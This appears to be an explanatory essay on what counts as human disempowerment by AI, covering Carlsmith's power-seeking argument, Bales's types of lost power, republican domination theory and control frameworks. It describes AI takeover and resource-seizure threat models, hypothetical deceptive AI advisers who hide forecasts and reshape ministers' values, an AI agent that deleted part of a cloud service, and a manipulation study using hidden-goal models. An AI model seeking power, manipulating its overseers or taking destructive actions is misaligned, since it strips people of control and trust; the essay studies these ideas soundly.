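# What counts as human disempowerment by AI: manipulation, collective control, partial loss and permanence

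## The claim that AI could disempower humanity, and the terms it uses

In debates about artificial intelligence, human disempowerment means humans losing power they would otherwise have. Writers on the worst risks from AI often name it alongside extinction as the outcome to avoid. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy, set out the possibility that by 2070 power-seeking by AI systems "will scale (in aggregate) to the point of permanently disempowering ~all of humanity". The next premise is that this disempowerment "will constitute an existential catastrophe." Much later writing has borrowed this way of stating the danger.

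Almost every word here has to be defined before anyone can judge whether the two premises are true. The definitions have to specify which people would have to lose power, which power, how much of it and for how long, and whether it matters if they agreed.

### Two premises in a longer argument

The two premises are the last of six. According to the first four, it first becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research or military strategy, and that make plans with a fair understanding of what they could gain from power over people. Second, developers have strong incentives to build such systems. Third, it is much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive enough to deploy. Fourth, some of the deployed systems seek power and cause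 more than $1 trillion of damage. Carlsmith gave each premise a probability, conditional on the ones before it.

The damage premise gives a figure of a trillion dollars, which Carlsmith compares to about six Hurricane Katrinas, but the disempowerment premise has no comparable measure. Carlsmith stresses that there is a very big difference between a trillion dollars of damage and the complete disempowerment of humanity. This is surely right, but the premise doesn't specify where between the two the line falls.

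The wording of the premise also varies. Carlsmith's abstract refers to "the full disempowerment of humanity", while the discussion of the final premise concerns the "permanent and unintentional disempowerment of ~all humans". "Full" describes how much power people lose, "permanent" how long the loss lasts, and "~all" how many people suffer it. A loss could be full but brief, or permanent but slight. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026), a critique of the argument, uses the "full disempowerment" version from a 2025 restatement by Carlsmith. That version doesn't mention permanence, but Thorstad includes it when explaining that the argument needs AI systems to pursue power so far that success would mean the "permanent and existentially catastrophic disempowerment of humanity". Thorstad objects that nobody has shown AI systems would pursue power that far, but also mentions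 another possible objection, which is to separate the different notions of disempowerment and ask whether the most troubling ones would come about.

Carlsmith conceded that the premises were too imprecise for real forecasting, and suggested in a footnote that the overall probability of "permanent human disempowerment by 2070" was "less ambiguous in meaning". It may be less ambiguous than a premise about whether one kind of AI system is "much harder" to build than another, but two people could agree on every fact about a future world and still disagree about whether its humans had been disempowered.

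### The decisions behind the words

Carlsmith uses "power" to mean, roughly, whatever is useful in some environment to many different agents with many different goals, such as money. This definition helps explain why an AI system might want power whatever its goals are, but it is less helpful for the part of the premise about humans. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales adopts Carlsmith's definition for the power that AI systems might gain, but distinguishes AI systems gaining power from humans losing it. Bales observes that most of the literature argues for the first and neglects the step from there to the second. For example, if an AI system made a fortune by inventing and selling a drug, it would gain power in Carlsmith's sense, but the patients would quite possibly gain power too.

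Even when humans do lose something, Carlsmith's definition of power as all-purpose usefulness is a poor guide to what they have lost. A rich, healthy person without a vote and a hungry voter lack different kinds of power. The definition covers both, and does not settle which of them a disempowered humanity would resemble.

The claim also depends on whose power counts. The "~" in "~all" means "nearly", so the premise can be true even if a few people keep their power. Carlsmith also counts nations, corporations and even parent-teacher organisations as "human" agents, though he adds that this doesn't necessarily make them harmless. Power held by a company's human directors therefore remains in human hands, however badly everyone else fares. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* compares humanity's position to that of chimpanzees, who have very little say in what happens to them even though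 no single human or institution rules the world. In the same way, many competing AI systems could leave humans out without any one of them being in charge. The comparison works well for a loss that falls on the whole species, but it doesn't help with a world in which one human holds all the power and eight billion hold none. In that world nearly all humans have lost power, but a human still decides what humanity does.

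Carlsmith is clear that losing all power would count as disempowerment, but less clear about partial losses. Humans might compromise with AI systems they can no longer dislodge, and so keep a share of power. Carlsmith thinks the situation would probably already be dire by then and doubts the arrangement would last, but treats it as short of disempowerment. Elsewhere, Carlsmith worries that humans could end up disempowered "relative to the power-seeking systems we've created". By this comparison, people could count as disempowered even if they were able to do more than ever before.

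The word "permanently" in the premise excludes a good deal. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the paper that introduced much of the field's vocabulary, Nick Bostrom classed a "Nazi-style Reich lasting for a decade" as an "endurable" global risk because humanity could eventually recover, horrible as it would be. By that standard, a tyranny of AI systems that collapsed after ten years would also be endurable. Carlsmith also requires that the loss be unintended.

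### Existential catastrophe

The final premise introduces a second technical term, "existential catastrophe". In 2002, Bostrom defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". An existential catastrophe is that outcome happening. Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) changed both halves of the definition, so that the extinction must be "premature" and the alternative is "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) gives a shorter version, "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Carlsmith loosely follows Ord and defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically lowers the value of the paths civilisation could realistically take.

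All of these definitions cover more than extinction, so they can include disempowerment. If people survive but can never again steer towards a good future, they may have lost their potential.

The word "humanity" has different meanings in Carlsmith's two premises. In the disempowerment premise, it means human beings and their institutions, but the definitions of existential catastrophe use it more widely. Bostrom's 2013 paper uses it for Earth-originating intelligent life, and explicitly not for the species *Homo sapiens*, while Ord includes any new kinds of moral agents that humans bring into being. So if AI systems took all power from human beings and went on to build a flourishing civilisation, human beings would be disempowered, but "humanity" in the wide sense might have kept its potential. Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, similarly concludes that the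 displacement of humans as the dominant beings on Earth need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, provided that their successors have the intelligence and sentience that made humans matter. Carlsmith accepts that someone optimistic about what AI systems would do with the future could reject the final premise, but does not share that optimism. The step from disempowerment to catastrophe therefore depends on a further claim about what the new holders of power would do, or about the value of human control itself.

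The term "potential" is also ambiguous, which matters especially for disempowerment. Ord deliberately left open how the set of possible futures determines humanity's potential. It might be the value of the best future still open, or the expected value of the future if humanity followed the best possible policy. Carlsmith points out that on the first reading, a takeover by AI systems or a totalitarian regime might destroy no potential at all, because the new rulers could still choose a wonderful future, even if they never would. Defining an existential catastrophe as any drastic fall in the expected value of the future avoids this result, but then merely learning that the universe is much smaller than astronomers thought could be an existential catastrophe. After comparing several definitions, Greaves favours one based on expected value and suggests that "potential", on its best reading, means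 the same thing, though she describes her arguments as less than watertight.

Introductions for general readers tend not to separate the claim that AI could disempower humanity from the claim that this would be an existential catastrophe. *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, a guide from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, makes five core claims, the third of which is that such systems could "successfully disempower humanity and cause an existential catastrophe". This combines Carlsmith's two premises, so a reader who doubts the connection between them has no obvious place to object.

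### Extinction, collapse and takeover

Three other outcomes are often called disempowerment, or something similar. Extinction means that no humans are left. Civilisational collapse is a large and lasting fall in societies' industrial, technological and institutional capacity. Bostrom called the permanent version "unrecovered collapse" in a 2013 paper. An AI takeover, as Bales defines it, involves AI systems "actively seizing power and disempowering humanity in doing so".

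Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, keep extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment apart as three endpoints. Their account of disempowerment is that humanity permanently loses meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course, together with any realistic means of getting it back. They write the existential outcome as a union of events:

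E = E_bio ∪ E_civ ∪ E_agency

Here E_bio is biological extinction, E_civ the permanent loss of sufficient civilisational capacity, and E_agency the permanent loss of meaningful human influence. Avoiding E means avoiding all three. Because the events can overlap and one process may cause several of them, multiplying the chances of avoiding each does not in general give the chance of avoiding them all. Evidence for one is also not by itself evidence for another. A claim of extinction requires an explanation of how a process reaches scattered populations that depend little on modern infrastructure, but a claim of disempowerment does not.

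Disempowerment can happen while humans flourish by most other measures. Bales imagines AI systems spreading into so many parts of life that the world becomes too complex for people to understand or meaningfully shape. Sienicki and Sienicki describe institutions that delegate one decision after another, each time for good reasons, until people can no longer revise the arrangement. Other writers call this process gradual disempowerment. In both cases, the population may be large and prosperous throughout, with no institution collapsing and no AI system seizing power.

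Bostrom's 2002 paper gives an example of extinction without takeover, in which humanity decides to stop having children, as the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement hopes it will. Bostrom thinks this unlikely. If it did happen, people would govern themselves until the last of them died, and with enough automation they might also keep essential services running. Whether this would count as disempowerment depends on how the term is used. Leonard Dung, in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, writes of "permanent disempowerment of humanity, e.g. human extinction", which makes extinction one form of disempowerment. Bales treats the two as linked but distinct, because extinction would plausibly end human influence over civilisation, but people can also lose that influence and survive. Dung's usage is harmless as long as readers don't take an argument for disempowerment as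 an argument that everyone will die.

Civilisation could also collapse without AI. In one of Greaves's examples, a nuclear war or a pandemic leaves a small population living at subsistence level, and advanced civilisation never returns. Whether the survivors have lost power depends on the definition. They have lost power in the sense of capacity, because they can do far less than people could before the collapse, but no one else rules them, so they still control the direction of their much smaller society.

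Takeover is the hardest of the three to separate from disempowerment, because Bales's definition of takeover already includes disempowerment. On a looser definition, where AI systems only have to seize power from humans, takeover can happen without disempowerment. Carlsmith imagines an AI system that has made so many copies of itself that humans could remove it only by a drastic step such as shutting down the internet. Humans might still confine its influence to a limited domain and go on running everything else. The system would then have taken and kept power without disempowering humanity as a whole, at least while those limits held.

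### Six test cases

All definitions of disempowerment include a world in which hostile machines hold the last humans captive and exclude one in which a minister uses a chatbot to check spelling. They differ on the cases in between. The six cases below are invented and are not forecasts. In each, humans and civilisation survive, and AI systems need not seize power by force.

- *The approving cabinet*: a cabinet approves whatever its AI advisers propose.
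- *The unwanted arms race*: rival states automate their armed forces, although none of them wants the result.
- *The single ruler*: one person rules the world through obedient AI systems.
- *The willing handover*: a population votes to hand its government to AI.
- *The reserved Earth*: humans govern Earth while AI systems control everything beyond it.
- *The hundred-year regency*: AI systems rule for a hundred years and then return power to humans.

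## Three kinds of power people could lose

Bales bases an account of disempowerment on a distinction from political theory between power over people and power to do things. In 1957, Robert Dahl described power over a person roughly as the ability to get that person to do what they otherwise wouldn't. Hanna Pitkin and Peter Morriss wrote about power-to, the capacity to do a broad range of things. Someone can have one kind without much of the other. A prison guard has a good deal of power over the prisoners, but perhaps little power to build the life the guard would like. A self-sufficient hermit has plenty of power to do things but no power over anyone.

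### Domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement

Bales counts power over people as disempowerment only when it is illegitimate, and calls this *domination*. To show why, Bales borrows an example from the philosopher Amy Allen, in which an honourable basketball coach decides how the team trains and who plays where. The players consent to this, and the coach uses the authority to improve their skills and careers, so it would be odd to say that the coach disempowers them. Bales mostly leaves open what makes power illegitimate, but suggests that it plausibly matters whether the holder could use it against the interests of the people under it, or without responding to those interests.

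*Incapacitation* is a loss of power-to. Bales focuses on the capacity to build a flourishing life, which includes finding food and shelter, forming friendships and doing something meaningful. *Disenfranchisement* affects humanity as a whole, to the extent that humans lack influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. Any human influence counts, even "the dictatorial whims of a single human". Bales adds that disenfranchisement resembles a loss of what Allen calls power-with, the ability to act together towards shared ends.

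Each of these losses can occur without the others. Suppose an AI system uses embarrassing secrets about the staff of one firm to make them run errands for it for an hour a week. The system dominates them, but they otherwise live well, and humans still decide the direction of civilisation. Or suppose an automated mine poisons the groundwater of a valley, so that the local farmers can no longer feed themselves or stay together as a community. The system running the mine doesn't need the farmers and gives them no orders. They are incapacitated but not dominated, and humans still decide the direction of civilisation.

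Disenfranchisement is harder to find by itself, because AI systems that steer a whole civilisation could usually coerce its inhabitants too. The reserved Earth comes close, if its humans have weapons powerful enough to deter interference. They live well and nobody can coerce them, but they have no say in what happens beyond Earth.

### An argument that uses "power" in two senses

The simplest argument that humans will lose power if AI systems gain it runs as follows:

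1. AI systems will gain a great deal of power.
2. Whenever one party gains power, another party loses it.
3. So other parties will lose power, and humans will probably be among them.

The "probably" is there because the losers could in principle be animals or aliens, though it would be surprising if AI systems gained power on a large scale and humans lost none. Bales describes power that fits the second premise as having a "dual nature". The more familiar term "zero-sum" would require a common unit for adding up gains and losses.

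The argument is valid only if "power" means the same thing in both premises. People usually expect AI systems to seek power because of the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that power in Carlsmith's sense, which is power-to, helps with many different goals. But the claim that one party's gain is another's loss is false for power-to, as the example of the AI system that sells a new drug showed.

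If "power" instead means domination, one party's gain is certainly another's loss, since nobody can dominate without someone to dominate. But the first premise then becomes that AI systems will dominate others, which is most of what the argument was meant to prove, and the instrumental convergence thesis doesn't establish it. Bales concludes that the argument equivocates between power-to and power-over.

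Power over people is certain to disempower them only when it is illegitimate. A basketball coach, for example, has power over the players but doesn't disempower them. Bales's claim that power-over has a dual nature therefore needs a small correction. Even a proof that AI systems would acquire power over people wouldn't show that people would be disempowered, unless someone also showed that the power was illegitimate.

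### Two ways to repair the argument

Bales offers two better arguments. One is that AI systems would have a reason to seek power over people in particular, because they could use human labour and stop humans from switching them off or building a rival. Bales assumes throughout that the systems' goals include no respect for human flourishing. They would therefore not hold this power for people's benefit, and it would plausibly amount to domination. Allen discusses another view, on which power is not domination if it in fact benefits the people under it, whatever the motive. On that view, an AI system that hired people at good wages might not dominate them. Bales thinks that it would, and that the harm of domination would have to be weighed against the benefit of the wages.

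This argument depends on several empirical claims, including that some AI systems will have *broadly scoped goals*, which apply over long periods and on a large scale. In Bales's example, a stock-trading system has a broad goal if it aims to make as much money as possible, with no limit on when or how, and a narrow one if it aims only to advise on one particular trade within the next minute. A system with a narrow goal has little reason to control civilisation, even if it has some power over people, but one with a broad goal may try to get as much work out of people as it can and may treat even minor interference as a threat. The argument therefore relies on broad goals to get from domination to large-scale incapacitation and disenfranchisement. Bales allows for exceptions, since many systems with narrow goals might together produce the same result without any of them aiming at it.

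The argument also requires AI systems with capabilities in an intermediate range, which Bales calls the Goldilocks zone. Systems below this range are too weak to take power over humans. Systems above it would lack both reasons for wanting that power, because they could do all the work better themselves and would have nothing to fear from human anger. The zone might not exist, since any system able to overpower humans might already no longer need them. If it does exist, AI should pass through it at some point, provided that AI improves fairly continuously. Disempowerment could also be temporary, because a system might subdue people while it is in the zone and leave them alone after moving beyond it.

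Finally, the argument works best if force is a better way than trade for an AI system to get human labour and prevent human threats, which is far from obvious. Countries often benefit from one another's labour through trade, partly because war harms even the winner. An AI system that attacked people would risk retaliation from humans with AI systems of their own, and if several systems were competing for power, humans might ally with some against others. People could still lose power through peaceful dealings. Critics have accused both the Bretton Woods institutions and China's Belt and Road Initiative of using economic ties to gain power over other countries. But anyone who expects AI systems to do the same has to explain how, and Bales thinks this makes the argument more complicated.

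Bales's other argument applies even if AI systems have no power over people. An AI system that gains power-to and uses it changes the world everyone else lives in. If it takes land, energy and factories for its own purposes, it may leave people with too little to live on, without giving anyone an order. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn about AI risk, made the extreme version of this point by observing that human bodies are also made of atoms an AI could use for something else.

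The argument from resources does not depend on a Goldilocks zone, because a system could deprive people of what they need even if they were neither useful nor dangerous to it. It depends more heavily on broadly scoped goals, since a system with modest goals would need only modest resources. It also requires that AI systems acquire resources in ways that leave less for others, whereas a system that invented a better mining technique might increase the supply for everyone.

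Bales thinks the case for human disempowerment is fairly strong if AI systems become radically more capable than humans and pursue power without limit in the service of broad goals, as Bostrom and Yudkowsky envisage. In 2024, he considered the existing arguments for these assumptions speculative and the question unsettled. Milder disempowerment requires weaker assumptions. For example, the staff with the embarrassing secrets could lose power to a system with quite a narrow goal.

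### Power that nobody uses

Under Bales's definition, an AI system could have power over people without ever using it. Bales accepts that AI systems would plausibly dominate humanity, even without using their power, if they controlled armies and economies and nothing made them heed human interests. But Bales focuses on power that AI systems actually use, and takes no position on whether unused power is already a loss for people.

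The philosopher Philip Pettit has revived a republican tradition in which freedom means the absence of domination. In his 1997 definition, one party dominates another to the extent that it has the capacity to interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in certain choices that the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary when nothing forces it to track the interests of the people affected, as they judge those interests. *Digital Domination* (2025), which applies Pettit's theory to AI, uses his 1996 definition, which has "with impunity and at will" in place of the condition about arbitrariness. Neither definition requires that anybody actually interfere.

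Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, state the same idea as a condition on freedom. Person A is free to make a choice to the extent that no other agent, B, has an uncontrolled ability to interfere in it. A's protection has to hold whatever A might come to want and, more importantly, whatever B might come to want, so it is not enough that B is unlikely to interfere. In their example, the slave of a kind master may be better off than the slave of a cruel one, but can act freely only as long as the master remains well disposed.

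Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies this to a superintelligent AI that cares about humans. It could override any human choice, so people would have the status of well-treated pets. Sparrow argues that an AI that interfered only for people's good would still be a dictator, though a benevolent one. Asking people what they want and carrying it out would not solve the problem either, because people are free under a power only if they can check it when its justifications fail to convince them. They could not overthrow a superintelligence as citizens can, in the last resort, overthrow a government. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) makes a similar point about central banks, whose independence is tolerable partly because legislators can change their mandates, and occasionally do. There is no such institution to reform when domination comes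 from the gap in ability itself.

The hardest case for Sparrow is an AI whose designers guarantee that it will never turn against people. If the guarantee is that the AI will never want to harm people, Sparrow thinks they are still at its mercy, because it could harm them if it did want to. They would be free only if the AI were unable even to form the wish. Sparrow doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, and is unsure whether a system with that limit would be a genuine agent.

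The most serious objection to counting unused power as domination is that, for any person, some group of other people could always stop them from doing something. A large enough group of neighbours, for example, could lock anyone in their own house. The political theorist Keith Dowding calls this the coalition problem, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018). If such unused power is domination, everyone is dominated all the time, and AI could hardly take away a freedom that nobody had. The objection is especially strong if disempowerment means losing power that people would otherwise have.

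Republicans have answered by narrowing what counts as an ability. Frank Lovett distinguishes groups that might conceivably act together from a "latent team", whose members have solved the problem of coordinating or are just about to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a professor facing a class with a homeless person who walks into an expensive restaurant to use the toilet. The students could throw the professor out, but no student can reasonably expect the others to join in. The diners and staff can reasonably expect one another to help remove the homeless person, so they dominate him or her in a way that the students don't dominate the professor.

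If this answer works, Sparrow's conclusion still stands, because a single superintelligent system has no coordination problem to solve. But the objection also raises the question of how free people are before any AI arrives. People who live under an unaccountable government are already dominated, on Pettit's definition, so a friendly superintelligence would change who dominates them rather than take away their freedom.

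*Freedom, AI and God* (Luck, 2024) gives a different reply to Sparrow. Each step of Sparrow's argument seems to apply equally to a perfectly good God, who could also override any human choice and whom nobody could overthrow. Anyone who would like such a God to exist must therefore reject one of the premises, and Luck suggests rejecting the premise that people should want unqualified freedom. Luck imagines a decadent future humanity that decides to wipe out alien civilisations, and argues that a friendly AI able to stop this would be better than one that could never act against human interests.

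Luck agrees with Sparrow that this AI dominates people but disputes that domination is always bad. This point is a stronger objection to Bales's definition, which requires the power to be illegitimate. If an AI can rightly hold power that people can't check, that power might not count as disempowerment. Luck is not confident, though, that a friendly AI would be the right kind of agent to hold it.

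The idea of domination has another limit, because republicans such as Pettit and Lovett hold that only agents can dominate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions warehouse workers whose hours and jobs depend on an algorithm and who cannot contest its decisions. If the algorithm is not an agent, the standard republican answer would be that other people use it to dominate the workers. That may be right for a warehouse, but it is less convincing for gradual disempowerment, where perhaps nobody in particular holds the power that people have lost.

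### Control as setting and reaching goals

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) avoids this difficulty by defining control without reference to a rival who might have it instead. It defines being in control as being able to set goals and achieve them. The goals must be plausibly attainable, which rules out winning the lottery without cheating, and they must not be things that would happen anyway, such as the sunrise. The definition also distinguishes having command over things from getting what one wants. The paper gives the example of a farmer who can't cook and so goes hungry even after a great harvest.

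They call whoever sets the goals an "entity", which can be a person, a company or even all of humanity. They call the means of achieving those goals a "system". Control has four requirements, and losing any of them means losing some control.

The entity must be able to *set goals and change them*. For example, a tourist stuck in traffic on the way to the airport can save the holiday by booking a later flight, but only if they are willing to change the plan.

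The system must have a working *control loop*, in which it senses what is happening, decides what to do, intervenes, and then senses the result. A truck driver can fail at any of these steps, for example if the sun dazzles them, if they are too tired to react sensibly to an obstacle, or if their brakes don't work.

The system must also have *requisite variety*, the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby's term for enough capacity to deal with whatever happens in its environment. A heating system that copes with ordinary winters may fail in a blizzard, and one that checks the temperature only once a year will fail in most weather. Only capacity that the system will actually use counts, so a powerful heater's extra capacity doesn't help if somebody has capped its output to save fuel.

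Finally, the goals of the system's parts must be *sufficiently aligned* with the goals of the whole. A delivery company's drivers don't need to share all its ambitions, but they do need to want to deliver the parcels. If the company pays a bonus for every barcode scanned at the right address, a driver can scan the parcels and keep them, and the company has then lost control to the driver. This requirement often conflicts with the need for capacity, because drivers with more discretion can handle more surprises but also have more ways to work against the company.

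Control is always over something specific. Chin and colleagues express this with a function f(g, s), which takes a goal g and a system s and returns "yes" if the goal is plausible and the system can reliably achieve it. An entity is in control of a goal if the function returns "yes" for at least one system available to it. It can therefore be in control of one goal but not another, even when one is a step towards the other.

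This is why losing control of AI systems and losing control of what people care about don't always happen together. Most definitions of "loss of control" that Chin and colleagues survey concern people failing to constrain or oversee an AI system. Sometimes that failure also takes away people's control of what they care about. In December 2025, an AI agent called Kiro inadvertently deleted and rewrote part of Amazon's cloud computing service, causing an outage of more than 13 hours. When Amazon lost control of the agent, its customers lost control of whatever they were doing with the service.

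People can also lose control of what they care about while every AI system does as its user asks. Chin and colleagues mention courts swamped with fake evidence made by AI. The courts cannot examine it all, so they can no longer reliably reach sound verdicts, even though no AI system has escaped oversight or gained control of the courts.

The reverse can happen too. Chin and colleagues give the example of the *Titanic*, which could have stayed afloat with four of its watertight compartments ruptured, but not with five. With four, the crew would have lost control of part of the ship but probably still reached New York. Similarly, a developer might lose track of an AI system that had copied itself to machines nobody could find, while people everywhere still reliably got food, medicine and fair trials. Whether this led to wider losses of power would depend on what the copies did and how much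 else relied on stopping them.

The definition is broad enough to count a truck's brief skid on a wet road as a loss of control, and Chin and colleagues readily accept that people have been losing control in their sense for a long time. It would need to specify which goals matter, and how many of them, to separate disempowerment from everyday failure.

A deeper problem is that people can stay in control by wanting less. A prisoner who has learned to want only what the prison allows may set goals and reach them every day. Bales's definition of incapacitation covers this case, because the prisoner clearly lacks the capacity to build a flourishing life. Chin and colleagues could answer that the prisoner has lost the ability to set goals in some areas of life, which they count as a partial loss of control. This answer is reasonable, but it makes control depend on the range of goals a person could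 pursue, which is very close to power-to.

### How the two frameworks classify one example

Suppose an AI system runs a city's water, transport and housing. The residents vote on what they want from these services, and the system has provided it for years. Nobody else knows how to run these services any more. The system could refuse a request at any time, but it never has, and everything known about its design suggests it never will.

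By Bales's definitions, the residents suffer neither incapacitation nor disenfranchisement, since they live well and their votes shape the city. But the system has power over them, because it could cut off the water until they complied. If its ability to ignore their interests makes this power illegitimate, as Pettit and Sparrow would insist, the system already dominates them. By Chin and colleagues' definition, the residents are in control of their services, because they can change their goals at the next vote, the system can meet those goals, and its own goals are aligned with theirs.

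The verdicts differ because Pettit requires robustness, while Chin and colleagues require reliability. Pettit's residents need protection even against an unlikely change in the system's behavior. For Chin and colleagues, how much reliability is enough depends on the context and on whoever sets the goal, and a very small chance of refusal could be acceptable.

If the residents decided to replace the system and found that they couldn't, Chin and colleagues would agree that the residents were not in control of this goal, even though the water still ran. If nobody had ever wanted to replace it, being unable to do so would not have kept any of them from a goal they had set, but Pettit would still say they had been unfree all along.

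## Humans who hold office but are manipulated or only approve

Unlike the residents of the automated city, the ministers in the approving cabinet might not decide for themselves what they want. They keep all their legal powers, but AI may shape what they believe, what they want and which papers they see. Whether they still have power depends on whether power means *nominal authority*, the formal right to decide, or *effective influence*, the degree to which outcomes would change if people's informed judgements changed.

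People held formal authority without real influence long before AI. British monarchs can refuse assent to any bill that Parliament passes, but none has done so since Queen Anne in 1708. Knowing the King's opinions would therefore help very little in predicting next year's laws.

### Power over what people want

In *Power: A Radical View* (1974), the political theorist Steven Lukes distinguished three dimensions of power. The first follows from Dahl's view that power is getting people to do what they otherwise wouldn't, and researchers can study it by looking for disagreements and seeing who wins. The second is agenda control, which means keeping an issue away from the people who would decide it. The third is shaping what people perceive and want, so that they accept an arrangement that goes against their interests. In that third case, a researcher who looked only for disagreements would find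 none and might conclude that nobody was exercising power.

To tell people who are content from people whom somebody has made content, Lukes asked what they would choose if they had a reasonable degree of autonomy and, in particular, were outside the influence of whoever holds the power.

Bales cites Lukes in a footnote about AI systems that influence civilisation indirectly by shaping human beliefs and preferences. Bales says that this isn't disenfranchisement but raises similar issues. It falls outside the definition of disenfranchisement because manipulated voters and ministers still make decisions that shape civilisation. But AI systems that chose everybody's preferences would set civilisation's direction as surely as if they had abolished elections.

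Bales's framework can still count a manipulated cabinet as disempowered, under the heading of domination, because manipulation is rarely a legitimate use of power.

### Three tests of whether the ministers have power

- *Formal right to decide*: the ministers have power if a proposal needs their approval to take effect.
- *Counterfactual influence*: they have power if the outcome would change were they to judge the proposal differently.
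- *Influence of uncorrupted judgement*: they have power if the outcome depends on what they would conclude when well informed and reasoning freely.

Let J be the judgement that the ministers actually reach, J* the judgement they would reach if they were well informed and reasoning freely, and O the outcome. The second test requires O to depend on J. The third requires O to depend on J*, usually through a chain:

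J* → J → O

A purely ceremonial role, like the monarch's, breaks the connection between J and O. Deception breaks the one between J* and J.

The third test requires more than an outcome that matches J*. Advisers might trick the ministers into approving a plan that fully informed ministers would also have approved. The plan would still have gone through if informed ministers would have opposed it, so the ministers' informed judgement had no influence on the outcome.

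### The approving cabinet in four versions

Suppose the AI advisers propose closing the country's smaller hospitals and spending the money on larger ones. The ministers approve, as they always do. The table gives the verdicts for four versions of the case.

| Version | Formal right | Counterfactual influence | Influence of uncorrupted judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and reliable advisers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
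| Deceptive advisers | Yes | Yes | No |
| Officials too tired to read | Yes | Only if they could start judging | Only through the advisers, if at all |
| Advisers who changed the officials' values | Yes | Yes | Depends on which values count |

Ministers have the same formal right in every version, so we can't use that right to distinguish between them. It still matters, because ministers who discover a problem can use it without staging a revolution.

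With honest and reliable advisers, the ministers read the case for and against the closures and agree with the plan. If they had cared more about travel times than surgical results, they would have rejected it. They have power on all three tests, even though they have never said no. A patient who follows every recommendation of a good doctor is in the same position. Unbroken approval is therefore weak evidence of lost power, and an outsider would learn more by seeing what happens when the advisers submit a bad proposal.

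Deceptive advisers might hide a forecast that the closures will kill several thousand people a year. The ministers pass the second test, since they would have stopped the plan if they had judged it to be bad. The advisers deceive them precisely because their judgement makes a difference. But the ministers fail the third test, because the plan goes through whatever they would have thought of it if they had been informed.

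The tired officials sign without reading. Whether they pass the second test depends on which change we imagine. If they came to strongly support small hospitals but kept signing papers unread, the hospitals would still close. If they read the paper and objected, the hospitals would stay open.

Officials who approve proposals without reading them still seem to have power if they are just lazy, because they could start reading tomorrow. Pettit would presumably have to agree, since he counts unused power as power. But officials who receive two thousand technical proposals a day don't seem to have the same power. They could refuse all of them, or some at random, but they couldn't pick out the bad ones.

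The tired officials might also have honest advisers, who work out what the officials would want and propose only that. The judgement the officials would make if they were informed then affects the outcome, though they never actually make it. Many politicians have had a private secretary who served them this way. The officials have influence only while the advisers keep serving them, so Pettit and Sparrow would say the officials are at the advisers' mercy.

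In the last and hardest version, the officials believed that every town should have a hospital when the advisers arrived. For ten years, the advisers opened their briefings with average survival rates, put the towns in an appendix, and praised whichever officials seemed least sentimental. The officials now know all the facts about the closures and sincerely approve of them. If they reasoned freely, they would accept the closures based on their present values but reject them based on their old ones.

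Defining control as setting and reaching goals has the same problem. Deceptive advisers clearly cause a loss of control, because Chin and colleagues list distorted sensing among the ways a control loop can fail. Officials with new values still set goals and reach them, so they seem to keep control. But Chin and colleagues also count replacing productive goals with unproductive ones as a failure, which requires a standard for telling the two apart.

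The philosopher John Christman has suggested, roughly, that a value is somebody's own if they wouldn't reject it on learning how they came to hold it. This test can identify manipulation by clumsy advisers, but thorough ones would also teach the officials to be grateful for the change, so the officials would pass. Asking whether the officials' earlier selves would have accepted the change would wrongly rule out personal growth, since a bigot would usually object to becoming tolerant. Whether the new values are the officials' own must therefore depend partly on how the advisers brought the change about.

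### Manipulation, persuasion and trust

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum argued in 2019 that manipulation is hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in the way somebody makes decisions. It differs from rational persuasion, because a person who offers an argument has to show it to the listener, and from coercion, which takes away options but leaves the victim's reasoning alone.

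Some manipulation is done openly, though, such as when a colleague openly sulks until a minister gives in. Michael Klenk has argued that manipulators are careless rather than secretive. They want to have an effect and don't care whether they give the other person good reasons. Robert Noggle holds that manipulation works by putting people into a faulty mental state, such as a false belief or a fear out of proportion to the danger.

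All three accounts count the deceptive advisers as manipulators. They probably also count the advisers who changed the officials' values, since these advisers chose the order of their briefings for its effect and the officials never noticed. If the advisers had instead argued openly against small hospitals for ten years, with defenders of small hospitals in the room, the officials might have come to the same values through persuasion. One test is whether the method would have worked equally well for the opposite conclusion. Flattery usually would, while a good argument usually wouldn't if the listener can check it and hear the replies.

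Education shapes people more deeply than any briefing, and it starts before they can agree to it. But a decent education gives children what they need to disagree with their teachers later. Trust in experts can be free in a similar way. A minister who can't follow the epidemiology can check an epidemiologist's record, ask for a second opinion, and consider whether the epidemiologist would admit a mistake. These checks stop working when every second opinion comes from the same AI system.

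An experiment at Google DeepMind suggests that manipulative techniques are a poor measure of how much influence a system has. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, 2026) define manipulation as influence that deliberately gets around or weakens a person's capacity to reason. They ran nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. One group talked to a version of Gemini 3 Pro that had a hidden goal and instructions to use techniques such as appeals to guilt and fear. A second group talked to a version that had a hidden goal but was instructed not to deceive. A third group read one-sided information cards instead of talking to an AI.

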